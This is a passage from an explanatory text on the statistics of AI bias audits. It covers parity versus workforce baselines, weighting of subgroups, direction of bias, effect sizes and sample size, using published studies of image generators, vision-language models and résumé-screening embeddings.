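The reference in the binomial test does not have to be 50:50. The auditor can set r to the actual share of women in the occupation. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) gives this share for 20 occupations, using data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The table below applies these figures to six of Hammad and Sowah's batches, assuming 50 images each. The 30% for scientists is Hammad and Sowah's figure, and the 16% is for engineers in general. Two rows give alternative counts because the published p-value indicates how uneven the split was but not which gender was in the majority.

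| Model and prompt | Women in 50 images | Women in the workforce | p-value against 50:50 | p-value against the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu, scientist | 16 | 30% | 0.015 | 0.76 |
| Emu, nurse | 41 | 87% | below 0.001 | 0.29 |
| Stable Cascade, scientist | 0 | 30% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Stable Cascade, nurse | 50 | 87% | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, hair stylist | 22 or 28 | 92% | 0.48 | below 0.001 |
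| DALL-E 3, chemical engineer | 20 or 30 | 16% | 0.20 | below 0.001 |

Emu's scientists and nurses look biased when tested against gender parity, but not when tested against the gender split of the workforce. The reverse is true for the hair stylists and chemical engineers. Only Stable Cascade's all-male scientists and all-female nurses look biased in both tests.

Gupta and Brown's own experiment shows the same effect. They had each of four generations of Stable Diffusion draw 100 images per occupation, using five wordings of the prompt, and labeled gender with a classifier called DeepFace. Of the 80 combinations of model and occupation, 64, or 80%, were further from 50:50 than the margin of error of 9.8 percentage points. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest of the four, drew women in 55% of its images of teachers. That is within the margin of error of parity but far below the 74% in the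 US workforce. Stable Diffusion XL drew men in 97% of its images of construction workers, which is far from parity but almost exactly matches the 96% in the real workforce.

Which model looks fairest can depend on the reference. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest, was on average 28.9 points away from 50:50, slightly closer than 3 Medium at 29.1. Compared with the workforce, 3 Medium did clearly better, underrepresenting women by an average of 20.4 points, against 27.1 for version 1.5 and 31.2 for XL. In these workforce averages, an excess of women in one job offsets a shortage in another, but Gupta and Brown found few cases of excess.

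A 50:50 reference is practical because it needs no data, doesn't go out of date and applies equally to a pilot in Ghana and a pilot in Norway. Hammad and Sowah make a moral argument for it, that pictures which keep linking a profession to one gender can narrow people's sense of who could succeed in it. Many such pictures would pass if the reference were the actual workforce. Hammad and Sowah cite a figure of 5.8% for women's share of airline pilots, and against that figure a batch of 50 pilots with no women has a p-value of about 0.12 and passes.

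The argument for using the workforce as the benchmark is that it separates the imbalance a model adds from the imbalance already in the labor market. A generator that matched the real gender split in every job would still fail a 50:50 test in most occupations, as would one that exaggerated every imbalance. A 50:50 test can also pass misleading images. Hammad and Sowah ask whether DALL-E 3 was "over-correcting" when 83% of its astronauts were women, compared with 16.9% of NASA's astronauts to date. A 50:50 test flags that batch, but it would pass one in which half the astronauts were women, about three times the real share.

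Workforce figures depend on how an occupation is defined. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (29% women in the US) or a maid (89%), and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. Women were 20% of the cleaners Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew, which is borderline against 29% but clearly fails against 46% or 89%. For scientists they used 48%, the figure for a category that includes both physicists (about 20% women) and psychologists (about 75%). Emu's batch of scientists, which passed easily against 30%, would have a p-value of about 0.02 against 48%. Prompts such as "a confident person" have no corresponding workforce figure.

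Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, argue that people can reasonably disagree about the target, so it should be declared. Their software lets the user of an image generator choose an even split, real-world statistics or a target of their own, and records the choice and its sources. When it finds no reliable statistics, as for "a smiling person", it defaults to an even split across skin tones. Declaring the reference would help an audit too. That doesn't make the reference right, but if the auditor also publishes the raw counts, a reader who prefers another can redo the test. The workforce is the relevant comparison for a claim that a model amplifies inequality, while an even split is easier to defend for a claim about what viewers will see.

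### Models that always give the same answer

Phi3.5 answered "calm" rather than "raging" for every one of the 924 images, in all four orders and with all three seeds. When every score is the same, the uncorrected H and the tie correction C are both zero. The test statistic is then zero divided by zero, which Gulati and colleagues' table shows as "nan", for "not a number". They counted the scenario as one without significant bias, so Phi3.5 has significant bias in 28 of 33 scenarios, or 84.8%. Excluding the scenario would give 28 of 32, or 87.5%.

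It is reasonable to count a scenario as unbiased when the model treats the two versions of each face alike, but here the wording of the question made that outcome likely. Few people with a neutral expression look as if they are raging, and when the options were "calm" and "raging", all seven models overwhelmingly chose "calm". Four of the seven showed no significant difference at the 0.01 level. When "raging" was replaced with the milder "agitated", only Phi3.5 showed none. An auditor can thus lower the share of scenarios counted as biased by offering an answer that hardly any face could fit.

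A model that ignored the picture and answered "doctor" for every face, or always picked option (a), would have a share of 0% across the whole audit, which is the best possible result on this measure. A model that refused every question would also get 0%, because all the faces would tie at 0 under Gulati and colleagues' scoring.

The binomial test gives the opposite result when a model always gives the same answer. An image generator that draws a man for every prompt fails every comparison with 50:50 and scores 100%. Because this test measures whether the people a model generates are mixed, while the other design measures whether the model distinguishes between people it is shown, auditors shouldn't compare a share from one with a share from the other.

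A generator that refuses requests produces no output to test for bias. Hammad and Sowah had to exclude Gemini because Google had suspended its generation of images of people after an outcry over pictures of Black men as Nazis. An auditor who kept such a model in the table would have to either report no share for it or count every empty batch as unbiased, which would rank it first. Publishing the number of refusals and of scenarios with identical answers next to the share would let readers tell a model that treats people equally from one that didn't respond to them.

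## Breaking the share down by category and by direction

A single share for a whole audit mixes very different questions, so auditors often split it by subject. Gulati and colleagues divided their job, trait and condition scenarios into eight subgroups. Three contain different kinds of job pairs. Two contain trait pairs, with 33 pairs of a positive and a negative trait in one and 8 other pairs, such as "fishing or sewing" and "geek or jock", in the other. The remaining three divide the 11 conditions into geography (such as "immigrant or local"), wealth (such as "rich or poor"), and education and religion.

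### Results in the eight subgroups

The table gives the average share of significant scenarios across the seven models, at a threshold of 0.01. "Attractiveness" is the comparison between filtered and unfiltered faces, and the column after it gives the lowest and highest share for any one model.

| Subgroup | Scenarios | Attractiveness | Lowest and highest model | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
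| Jobs, gender stereotype | 19 | 73.7% | 63.2%, 84.2% | 93.2% | 74.4% | 50.4% |
| Jobs, racial stereotype | 12 | 79.8% | 66.7%, 91.7% | 86.9% | 59.5% | 70.2% |
| Jobs where looks matter | 8 | 91.1% | 75%, 100% | 75.0% | 85.7% | 64.3% |
| Traits, positive or negative | 33 | 92.6% | 84.8%, 100% | 68.8% | 69.7% | 58.0% |
| Traits, other | 8 | 71.4% | 50%, 100% | 92.9% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| Geography | 4 | 89.3% | 75%, 100% | 64.3% | 75.0% | 100% |
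| Wealth | 5 | 85.7% | 60%, 100% | 31.4% | 48.6% | 62.9% |
| Education and religion | 2 | 64.3% | 50%, 100% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 100% |
| All scenarios | 91 | 83.8% | 79.1%, 90.1% | 76.5% | 69.2% | 62.3% |

Gender made a statistically significant difference in 76.5% of results overall, but in 93.2% of those for jobs with a gender stereotype and 31.4% of those for wealth. Race made a difference in every geography scenario for every model. The models were most likely to answer "immigrant" or "foreign" for Indian faces and least likely to for White faces.

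Attractiveness has the highest total but doesn't lead in every row. Across the 39 job scenarios, gender made a significant difference in 87.5% of results and attractiveness in 79.1%. Attractiveness leads overall because of the 33 positive-or-negative trait pairs, which make up more than a third of the audit. The researchers chose many of these words because they seemed likely to show an attractiveness bias. Without these pairs, gender would lead attractiveness by 80.8% to 78.8%.

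The attractiveness and gender tests used all 924 images, but the race test used only the 600 from the racially diverse collection, and the age test used the other 324. The race and age tests therefore had less statistical power, which may partly explain their lower totals.

The filter's effect also depended on who was in the picture, which a share computed over all the faces does not show. Gulati and colleagues computed H separately for photos of men and women in each scenario, then compared the two values across all 91 scenarios. In all seven models, the filter made a bigger difference for women. Its effect also tended to be weaker for Asian and Black faces than for others, and for older people than for middle-aged ones.

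The version of the study that Gulati and colleagues published in conference proceedings in October 2025 still gives the attractiveness total as 86.2% in the abstract and 83.8% in the table. Seven models and 91 scenarios make 637 results. The table's rows add up to 534 significant results, or 83.8%, while a share of 86.2% would require 549.

An earlier version of the study supports the idea that the higher figure comes from a looser threshold. Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering an Attractiveness Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested only LLaVA 1.5, also with 91 scenarios and 924 images. They found gender, age and race biases in 83%, 73% and 57% of scenarios, compared with 78.0%, 63.7% and 46.2% for the same model in the later table. Tightening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 would lower all three figures, although the researchers may have changed other things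 between versions. The better figure to quote is 83.8%, because readers can recalculate it from the table.

### Subgroups with very few scenarios

The share for education and religion can only be 0%, 50% or 100% because there are only two scenarios. Five models had 50% for attractiveness and two had 100%, for an average of 64.3%, or 9 results out of 14. The decimal makes this figure look as precise as the 92.6% for trait pairs, which is based on 231 results, 214 of them significant. The 14 results are also less informative than they seem, because they come from seven models answering the same two questions.

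Differences between models are hard to interpret for the same reason. The gap between 50% and 100% for education and religion is one scenario. Among the 33 trait pairs, the gap between the lowest and highest model is only 15 points but represents five scenarios.

Chance affects the share far more in a small subgroup than in a large one. Suppose a model has an 80% probability of showing a significant difference on any question of a certain kind. With two such questions, it would score 100% in about 64% of audits, 50% in 32% and 0% in 4%. With 33 questions, it would score between 67% and 94% in about 95% of audits.

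Small denominators make some claims easy to check. Gulati and colleagues write that they observed no significant effects of age or gender on the education question. That question is in a subgroup of two, so a share of 100% means that both questions showed an effect. Their tables report 100% for gender in DeepSeek and for age in Molmo, Qwen2 and Pixtral. The statement may describe the typical model, but it can't be true of all seven.

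Publishing counts instead of percentages would avoid most of these misreadings. Readers are likely to compare "50%" with the other rows, but few would conclude much from "one of two".

### How the weighting changes the total

The total of 83.8% gives each scenario equal weight, so large subgroups dominate it. In general,

total = sum over subgroups of (weight of the subgroup × share in the subgroup)

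When every scenario counts equally, the weight of a subgroup is its number of scenarios divided by 91. The 33 trait pairs then have a weight of 36%, and the two questions on education and religion have 2%. If every subgroup counts equally, each of the eight has a weight of 12.5%. These are the totals under both schemes:

| Difference tested | Every scenario counts equally | Every subgroup counts equally |
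|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| Gender | 76.5% | 71.2% |
| Age | 69.2% | 68.4% |
| Race | 62.3% | 71.5% |

When subgroups count equally instead of scenarios, the attractiveness total falls by less than three points, but race moves from last place to second. Race's share is 100% in two small subgroups, geography and education and religion. Their six scenarios make up 7% of the total when scenarios count equally and 25% when subgroups do.

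The weighting can also change the order of the models. For attractiveness, Pixtral has a higher share than Qwen2 when every scenario counts equally (86.8% against 81.3%), but a lower share when every subgroup does (81.5% against 85.7%). Much of this reversal comes from a single scenario, because Qwen2 showed a significant difference on both questions about education and religion, and Pixtral on only one. That scenario adds 1.1 points to Qwen2's share when scenarios count equally and 6.25 points when subgroups do.

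Neither scheme is neutral, because counting scenarios equally gives most weight to the subjects for which the researchers happened to find the most word pairs, and counting subgroups equally depends on where they drew the boundaries. Gulati and colleagues sort the 11 conditions into five kinds (economic status, immigration status, place of residence, education and religion) when describing their method, but use three in their results. Weighting the five kinds equally would produce yet another total.

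Auditors can better justify their choice of weights when they have a particular use in mind. For a tool that sorts job applications, questions about occupations, diligence and honesty matter more than whether someone looks like a city dweller. A general-purpose model has no obvious set of weights, which is a good reason to publish the count for every subgroup and let readers combine them.

### Differences that may not be unfair

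The filter changed answers significantly in 91.1% of results for the eight job pairs where looks matter, such as news anchor or copywriter. Gulati and colleagues included these pairs to see whether models rely on attractiveness where it is relevant as well as where it isn't. They expected a high share for these pairs, and it is hard to call that unfair.

These eight pairs inflate the total only slightly, since leaving them out lowers it from 83.8% to 83.1%. The other categories are less clear-cut. Gulati and colleagues treat the 33 trait pairs as a context in which attractiveness provides "no meaningful information". All seven models showed a significant difference on trustworthy or untrustworthy, chic or outdated, and neat or sloppy. The assumption is convincing for the first of these pairs but less so for the other two, because their words partly describe how a person looks, and a filter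 that smooths the skin plausibly makes someone look better groomed.

The same question arises with happy or sad. Everyone in the photos has a neutral expression, so neither answer has much support. But if the filter subtly changes the eyes or mouth, a model could be responding to the apparent expression rather than to beauty. All seven models again showed a significant difference. On honest or sleazy, where appearance is no guide, only five of the seven did.

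Significance tests can't show which differences are unfair. An auditor could label each scenario before running the test, for example by whether the attribute is legitimately relevant to the answer, and then report a share for each label. People would disagree about some labels, but they could see where they disagreed. Labels assigned after the test would be less trustworthy, because the auditor could label awkward results harmless.

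### Six racial groups or two

Race made a significant difference in 62.3% of results across all 91 scenarios. Gulati and colleagues also give a figure of 35.7% for the 12 job pairs with a racial stereotype. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't show that race matters less for these jobs than for other questions.

The 62.3% comes from the test of all six racial groups (Asian, Black, Indian, Latino, Mixed-race and White), while the 35.7% comes from the test of only the two groups that each stereotype concerns. On the six-group test, the figure for the same job pairs is 70.2%, which is above the average for all scenarios.

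The question of whether someone is a cleaner or a manicurist illustrates the difference. The stereotype links Latino workers with cleaning and Asian workers with manicures. If a model answered "cleaner" for 40% of Latino faces, 40% of Asian faces and 60% of Black faces, a six-group test with enough images would show a significant difference because the rate for Black faces is higher, but a test of Latino against Asian faces would not. In the actual two-group test of this pair, none of the seven models showed a significant difference.

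The two tests can give very different results. Gemma had a significant difference in 10 of the 12 job pairs in the test with six groups, but in 4 in the test with two groups. For LLaVA 1.5, the counts were 4 with six groups and 3 with two.

The 35.7% is an average of very different results. Gulati and colleagues published H for every pair of model and job, so the 84 results can be sorted by the groups involved.

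| Groups in the stereotype | Job pairs | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 3 | 15 of 21 |
| Latino and Black | 3 | 7 of 21 |
| Latino and White | 3 | 6 of 21 |
| Black and Asian | 1 | 1 of 7 |
| Asian and White | 1 | 1 of 7 |
| Latino and Asian | 1 | 0 of 7 |

Half of the significant results come from the three pairs that compare Black and White faces. All seven models chose "bus driver" over "aircraft pilot" significantly more often for Black faces than for White ones. Six of the seven likewise chose "security guard" over "farmer" more often for Black faces. Readers can't tell from the overall share of about a third that one stereotype appeared in every model and another in none.

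The six-group figure fits the claim that a person's race affects the answer. The two-group figure fits the narrower claim that models reproduce a particular stereotype, although that claim also requires the difference to match the stereotype's direction.

### Adding a direction to the count

A plain share ignores which group a model favors. For instance, DALL-E 3 drew more women than men in 28 of Hammad and Sowah's 30 professions, yet it had the same share of significant scenarios as Emu. To add direction, an auditor splits the N scenarios into three groups:

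- those with a significant difference in the expected direction
- those with a significant difference in the opposite direction
- those with no significant difference

Gulati and colleagues' count of the attractiveness halo effect works this way. A scenario counts only if the filter makes a significant difference and the filtered faces have the higher average score for the positive trait. These are the results for the 33 trait pairs:

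| Model | Filtered faces favored | Unfiltered faces favored | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 31 | 0 | 2 |
| Phi3.5 | 28 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 3 | 2 |
| Molmo | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen2 | 28 | 1 | 4 |
| Pixtral | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| All seven | 210 of 231 | 4 of 231 | 17 of 231 |

DeepSeek's three reversed scenarios are obedient or unruly, peaceful or controversial, and honest or sleazy. Its average score for "obedient" was 0.72 without the filter and 0.68 with it, for "peaceful" 0.81 and 0.79, and for "honest" 0.84 and 0.82. The fourth reversal is Qwen2's, also on peaceful or controversial. DeepSeek ties with Gemma at 31 of 33 scenarios with statistically significant bias. Without its three reversals, DeepSeek has 28 scenarios with a halo effect, tied with Phi3.5 and Qwen2 for the lowest number in the table.

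Across all seven models, the halo effect appears in 210 of 231 results, or 90.9%. The share rises to 92.6% when the 4 reversals are included. In their discussion, Gulati and colleagues describe the whole 92.6% as a preference for linking filtered faces with positive words, which slightly overstates the preference. With so few reversals, the correction barely weakens the finding.

In the job scenarios, 124 of 133 results for gender stereotypes were significant, and in all of them the models linked men more strongly with the stereotypically male job. For racial stereotypes, 28 of 84 results were significant in the stereotyped direction and 2 in the opposite direction. In those two, Molmo chose "cleaner" over "farmer" more often for White faces than for Latino ones, and Pixtral chose "landscaper" over "postal service clerk" more often for Black faces than for Latino ones.

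Counting significant results by direction requires someone to decide which trait in each pair is positive, which a plain count does not. Most of the 33 pairs are uncontroversial, but "obedient" is a debatable virtue, and the list has "fun" as positive and "conservative" as its negative counterpart. All seven models chose "fun" significantly more often for filtered faces. If the labels for "fun" and "conservative" were swapped, the number of results showing the halo effect would drop from 210 to 203, and the number of reversals would rise from 4 to 11.

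The direction can also be ambiguous because it comes from average scores, while the Kruskal-Wallis test uses ranks. Suppose five women get 0, 7, 7, 7 and 7 stereotyped answers out of twelve, and five men get 6, 6, 6, 6 and 12. The men have the higher average, 7.2 against 5.6, but the women have the higher rank sum, 31 against 24, so an auditor could report either group as favored. Molmo's result for chef or baker comes close to this situation. The difference between men and women is significant at 0.001, yet both averages round to 0.50.

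A difference among more than two groups has no single direction, so the 62.3% for race and the 69.2% for age can't be divided into favorable and unfavorable differences. An auditor would have to compare the groups two at a time, as Gulati and colleagues did for the racial job stereotypes.

Some auditors may be tempted to combine the counts into one net share:

net share = (scenarios in the expected direction − scenarios in the opposite direction) / N

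For DeepSeek's trait pairs this gives (28 − 3)/33, or 76%. However, opposite biases cancel in the net share. A hiring model that favored men for 13 jobs and women for 13 others would have a net share of zero, as would a model that treated everyone alike. Both could produce a balanced workforce overall, but under the first model a woman applying for one of the 13 jobs where men are favored would be at a disadvantage. The three separate counts distinguish the two models.

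### Who won in the résumé tests

Wilson and Caliskan reported their résumé study in this three-way form. They tested three embedding models (E5, GritLM and SFR), which convert texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. All three were built on Mistral 7B, a 2023 language model, and are now of historical interest.

The researchers put first names associated with Black or White men and women at the top of 554 real résumés, always with the last name Williams. For each job description, they took the 10% of résumés that the model rated most similar to it. They then used a chi-square test to compare how many résumés from each group made this shortlist. They ran 27 of these tests for race and 27 for gender.

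According to the abstract, the models favored White names in 85.1% of cases and female names in only 11.1%. These percentages come from separate sets of tests. In the gender tests, the models favored men's names in 51.9% of cases, and the remaining 37% showed no significant difference.

All three wins for women's names came from GritLM, for engineers, sales workers, and marketing and sales managers. Only 15.4% of the engineers in the US workforce data were women, so the model wasn't simply matching names to the usual gender for the job. Black names won only with E5, and only for managers and secondary school teachers.

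The race percentages don't fit 27 tests, but they come close to 69, 7 and 5 out of 81, which is three times 27. Wilson and Caliskan mention that the other two models never favored Black names "at any threshold", so they may have combined results from shortlists of three different lengths. If so, the 81 tests reuse the same résumés and provide far less evidence than 81 independent tests would.

Wilson and Caliskan repeated the race tests with résumés cut down to a name and a job title, and again with a different set of White names.

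| Version | White names favored | Black names favored | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full résumés | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Name and job title only | 62.9% | 33.3% | 3.8% |
| Equally common names | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |

Shortening the résumés raised the overall share of significant tests only slightly, from 93.7% to 96.2%. But the share of tests that favored Black names almost quadrupled, which an auditor tracking only the overall share would have missed.

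In the gender tests, the plain share rose from 63% to 85.2% when the résumés were shorter. Wilson and Caliskan describe this as more biased, and the gaps in selection rates between the groups also grew. However, all of the additional significant tests favored women's names, raising their total from 3 to 9. The total for men's names stayed at 14, so their lead shrank from 11 tests to 5. Significant differences between men and women became more common but favored men less consistently.

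Changing the names had an even larger effect. In the main tests, the White names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black ones in a large collection of text, because White people outnumber Black people in the US by about that ratio. When names such as John and Sarah were replaced with White names about as common as the Black ones, such as Wilbert and Aileen, Black names were favored in more than half of the tests.

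Both sets of names are defensible, the first because it is closer to the mix of applicants an employer would see, and the second because it does more to separate race from name familiarity. The second set still doesn't fully isolate race, since some of its names, including Mildred and Ethel, may suggest an older applicant. The original 85.1% is therefore good evidence that these models would have put many Black applicants at a disadvantage under realistic conditions, but weak evidence that race itself was the cause.

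Splitting the names by both race and gender produced a further complication. These are the results of 27 tests for each pair of groups, using the original names:

| Comparison | First group won | Second group won | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| White men and White women | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Black men and Black women | 4 | 18 | 5 |

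White men's names were favored over Black men's names in every test, so Black men fared worse than the overall race figures suggest. Men's names were favored in more tests than women's when the researchers pooled the races, but, oddly, women's names were favored more often within each race.

This isn't necessarily an error, because each comparison drew its shortlist from the top 10% of a different pool of résumés. If résumés with White names fill most of the places when all four groups compete, the pooled shortlist includes lower-ranked White applicants who would miss a shortlist drawn from White names alone. Men could be ahead among these additional résumés without being ahead at the very top. The counts also record only which group won each test, not by how much, so a lopsided result counts the same as a narrow one.

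## Sample size and the size of the difference

A p-value can be small because the difference between the groups is large or because the auditor collected many samples. The share of significant scenarios doesn't separate these two causes, so two auditors can report very different shares for the same model if one ran more prompts.

### The expected share

Suppose that a fraction r of an audit's scenarios involve a real difference, however small, and that the model treats the groups exactly alike in the rest. The test flags scenarios with a real difference at a rate equal to its average power, and scenarios without one at a rate equal to alpha. Therefore

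expected share = r × (average power) + (1 − r) × alpha

The fraction r depends on the model and the questions, and the auditor chooses alpha. Average power rises with the number of samples, so a biased model gets a worse score when the auditor collects more samples.

Suppose an image generator draws men 60% of the time for some job, and an auditor tests it against 50:50 with the exact binomial test at a threshold of 0.05. With 50 images, the auditor flags the job if at least 33 show the same gender, which happens about 24% of the time. With 200 images, the cut-off is 115 and the auditor flags the job 79% of the time. With 1,000 images, the cut-off is 532 and the auditor flags it more than 99.9% of the time. A simpler test based on the normal distribution has slightly lower cut-offs, and flags the job 34% of the time with 50 images and 83% with 200.

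These are the chances of a flag for several true splits:

| True split | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 52:48 | 4% | 7% | 23% | 98% |
| 55:45 | 8% | 26% | 88% | over 99% |
| 60:40 | 24% | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |

The first row starts below 5% because counts are whole numbers, so the exact test uses the nearest cut-off that keeps the false alarm rate under that level.

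Now suppose a generator has 100 scenarios, 25 with each of these splits. With 50 images per scenario, the auditor will on average report statistically significant bias in 10% of the scenarios. For the same generator, that average rises to 29% with 200 images per scenario, 54% with 1,000 and 76% with 10,000.

In this example a quarter of the scenarios are perfectly even, which limits the share to about 76%. Real models probably have few such scenarios, because two different inputs rarely lead to exactly the same probabilities. Unless a model always gives the same answer, its share will therefore approach 100% as samples accumulate, even if most differences are trivial.

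Published audits of image generators differ enough in sample size to change how often a test would flag the same split. Lyu and colleagues used 20 images per prompt, Hammad and Sowah used 50, and Gupta and Brown used 100. At these sample sizes, the exact test would flag a 60:40 split 13%, 24% and 46% of the time, respectively.

An auditor can't easily estimate r from the share, because average power depends on the size of the real differences, which the audit is meant to measure.

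### Large and small gaps count alike

The share of flagged scenarios counts small and large differences equally, as two of Gemma's results in the study by Gulati and colleagues show. Gemma's average score for "peaceful" rather than "controversial" was 0.63 with the beauty filter and 0.61 without it. For "professional" rather than "amateur", the averages were 0.54 and 0.10. The H values were 6.93 and 388.25, both above the cut-off of 6.63, so each pair adds one flagged scenario.

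Dividing H by the number of scores minus one turns it into an effect size called epsilon-squared:

epsilon-squared = H / (n − 1)

The effect size, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the variation in ranks that the grouping accounts for. With 924 images, it is 0.0075 for "peaceful or controversial" and 0.42 for "professional or amateur".

The same formula gives the smallest epsilon-squared that a test can flag, which is the cut-off for H divided by n − 1. This minimum differs between the comparisons in the study, all of which used a threshold of 0.01:

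| Comparison | Images | Cut-off for H | Smallest epsilon-squared flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or gender | 924 | 6.63 | 0.007 |
| Six racial groups | 600 | 15.09 | 0.025 |
| Three age groups | 324 | 9.21 | 0.029 |
| Two racial groups | 200 | 6.63 | 0.033 |

A difference between Latino and Black faces, for example, had to be more than four times as large as one between men and women to count as statistically significant. This probably explains some of the gap between the 35.7% for racial job stereotypes and the 93.2% for gender ones.

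Gemma's results were significant on 31 of the 33 trait pairs. If the study had used only 100 images and found the same epsilon-squared values, 26 pairs would be significant. With 9,240 images, all 33 would be. In practice, the values would shift somewhat in a new sample, especially the smallest ones, which may be due to chance alone.

A minimum gap between the average scores is easier to interpret. Requiring a gap of at least 0.10 leaves 22 of Gemma's 31 flagged pairs, which lowers the share from 94% to 67%. The nine that drop out include honest or sleazy (0.72 against 0.67) and accepting or racist (0.71 against 0.69). The table below gives the same count for six of the seven models at three minimums, including gaps in either direction.

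| Model | Significant at 0.01 | Gap of at least 0.05 | At least 0.10 | At least 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral | 33 | 31 | 25 | 18 |
| Gemma | 31 | 29 | 22 | 15 |
| DeepSeek | 31 | 27 | 18 | 8 |
| Molmo | 30 | 27 | 20 | 6 |
| Qwen2 | 29 | 26 | 24 | 6 |
| Phi3.5 | 28 | 25 | 21 | 14 |

The published averages have only two decimals, so a few pairs on the boundary could fall on either side of it. Gemma, for example, has three pairs with a gap of 0.09.

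The order of the models depends on the minimum difference required. Phi3.5 has the fewest significant pairs when there is no minimum, but more than twice as many as Qwen2 at a minimum of 0.20. Its reactions to the filter are either large or close to zero, while many of Qwen2's are moderate. DeepSeek ties with Gemma without a minimum but falls well behind it at 0.10. Only Pixtral stays at the top throughout.

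A larger gap can also come with a smaller epsilon-squared. With the filter, DeepSeek's average for "secure" rather than "insecure" rose by only 0.05, from 0.70 to 0.75, with an epsilon-squared of 0.17. Its average for "friendly" rather than "hostile" rose by 0.15, with an epsilon-squared of only 0.08. When most faces have nearly the same score, a small shift can move many of them past each other in the ranking. Epsilon-squared is therefore a better measure of how cleanly the filter separates the two sets of photos, while the gap measures how much the filter changes the chance of a favorable answer, which matters more to the person in the photo.

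### How many samples there really are

All of these calculations assume the auditor knows the number of samples. That number is harder to determine than it seems, because audits often give a model the same face, name or question many times.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that an auditor runs ten résumés from men and ten from women through a model 20 times each. The output for a given résumé is always the same, "yes" for six of the men and "yes" for four of the women. If the auditor counts every answer, men get 120 yeses out of 200 and women get 80 out of 200, with a p-value of about 0.00006. But the 19 repeats of each answer add no information. If the auditor instead counts each résumé once, the same kind of test gives a p-value of 0.37.

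Most models do vary their answers, so repeats are worth something, but less than new faces or résumés. Suppose an auditor shows a model k faces from a group and collects m answers for each. Let B be the variance between faces in how often the model says "confident", and W the average variance between answers for the same face. The standard error of the group's average is then

√((B + W/m) / k)

More answers per face reduce only the second term. With B at 0.05 and W at 0.20, the results are as follows.

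| Faces | Answers per face | Total answers | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 12 | 600 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 3.2 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 2.0 |

The 600 answers about 50 faces give about as much information as 188 answers about 188 different faces. An auditor who treated them as 600 independent samples would calculate a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 3.7. When comparing two groups that the model treats alike on average, that auditor would wrongly flag a difference about 27% of the time at a significance threshold of 0.05.

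Gulati and colleagues avoid most of this problem by testing one averaged score per image, although they still count each person twice in their gender, age and race tests.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) faced the same issue on a far larger scale in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They wrote about 12,000 sentences with a gap for a name and filled the gap with the names of politicians, countries or companies. Each sentence contains enough information to answer the question, such as whether a country's promise is credible, so the name shouldn't affect the answer. They ran the sentences through 16 models in three languages with four kinds of prompt, which produced about 1.9 billion data points.

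With that many answers, almost any difference would be significant if each answer counted separately, so Elbouanani and colleagues average the scores for each name before testing. Each country's score combines up to 777,600 answers but counts as one number in the test. The sample is 984 politicians, 228 countries or 1,200 companies, and adding sentences can't increase it.

Averaging by name suits the claim that models treat one kind of politician or country differently from another. For a claim about only one particular prompt, repeated runs of that prompt are the right sample, since each run is a new draw from the model's possible answers. Repeated runs of a few prompts don't support a claim about prompts in general.

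Some figures in Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, show how much the right number of runs depends on the questions. Żatuchin reanalyzed studies that asked language models to recommend brands, and measured reliability with a coefficient G. If C is the variance between prompts and R the variance between repeated answers to one prompt, then with n runs

G = C / (C + R/n)

With 250 different questions, G was 0.96 at five runs. With five versions of a single question about gifts, it was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52. Reaching a G of 0.8, a common target, takes n = 4R/C runs. The 250 questions would need only one or two runs each. The gift question would need about 19 runs if its G at five runs were 0.52, the top of the interval, and no number of runs would be enough if it were 0.00.

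These figures should be read with some caution because Żatuchin had to withdraw parts of an earlier version that came from synthetic data, and is affiliated with a company that uses the method in a product. The corrected version also contains a simulation in which five runs per prompt had only a 15% to 19% chance of detecting a large difference. It took 15 to 25 runs per prompt to reach an 80% chance.

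Another solution is to model the repeats instead of averaging them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends generalized linear mixed models for AI benchmarks. These separate the variation between questions from other variation and estimate how hard each question is. In a fairness audit, such a model could give every face and every wording its own adjustment while estimating the difference between groups. It uses all the answers without assuming they are independent, but its results depend on how well the model is specified.

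### Requiring a minimum difference

The simplest way to avoid counting trivial differences is to require a minimum size of difference as well as statistical significance. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) applies both requirements in an audit that compares AI developers rather than demographic groups. In the audit, 18 models from six developers filled gaps in short passages by choosing from five options scored from 1 to 5. The passages measured 18 tendencies, such as flattery and overconfidence.

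Two developers count as different only if the p-value is below 0.05 after a multiple-testing correction and Cohen's d is at least 0.2 in either direction. Of 230 comparisons, 79 met both conditions. Bosnjakovic includes the second condition because each developer has several hundred scores, enough to make a difference of a tenth of a point on the five-point scale statistically significant.

The invented image generator has 25 scenarios at each of four splits. Suppose its auditor now flags a scenario only if the result is significant and the observed split is at least 55:45.

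| Images per scenario | Expected share, significance only | Expected share with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 29% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 76% | 38% |

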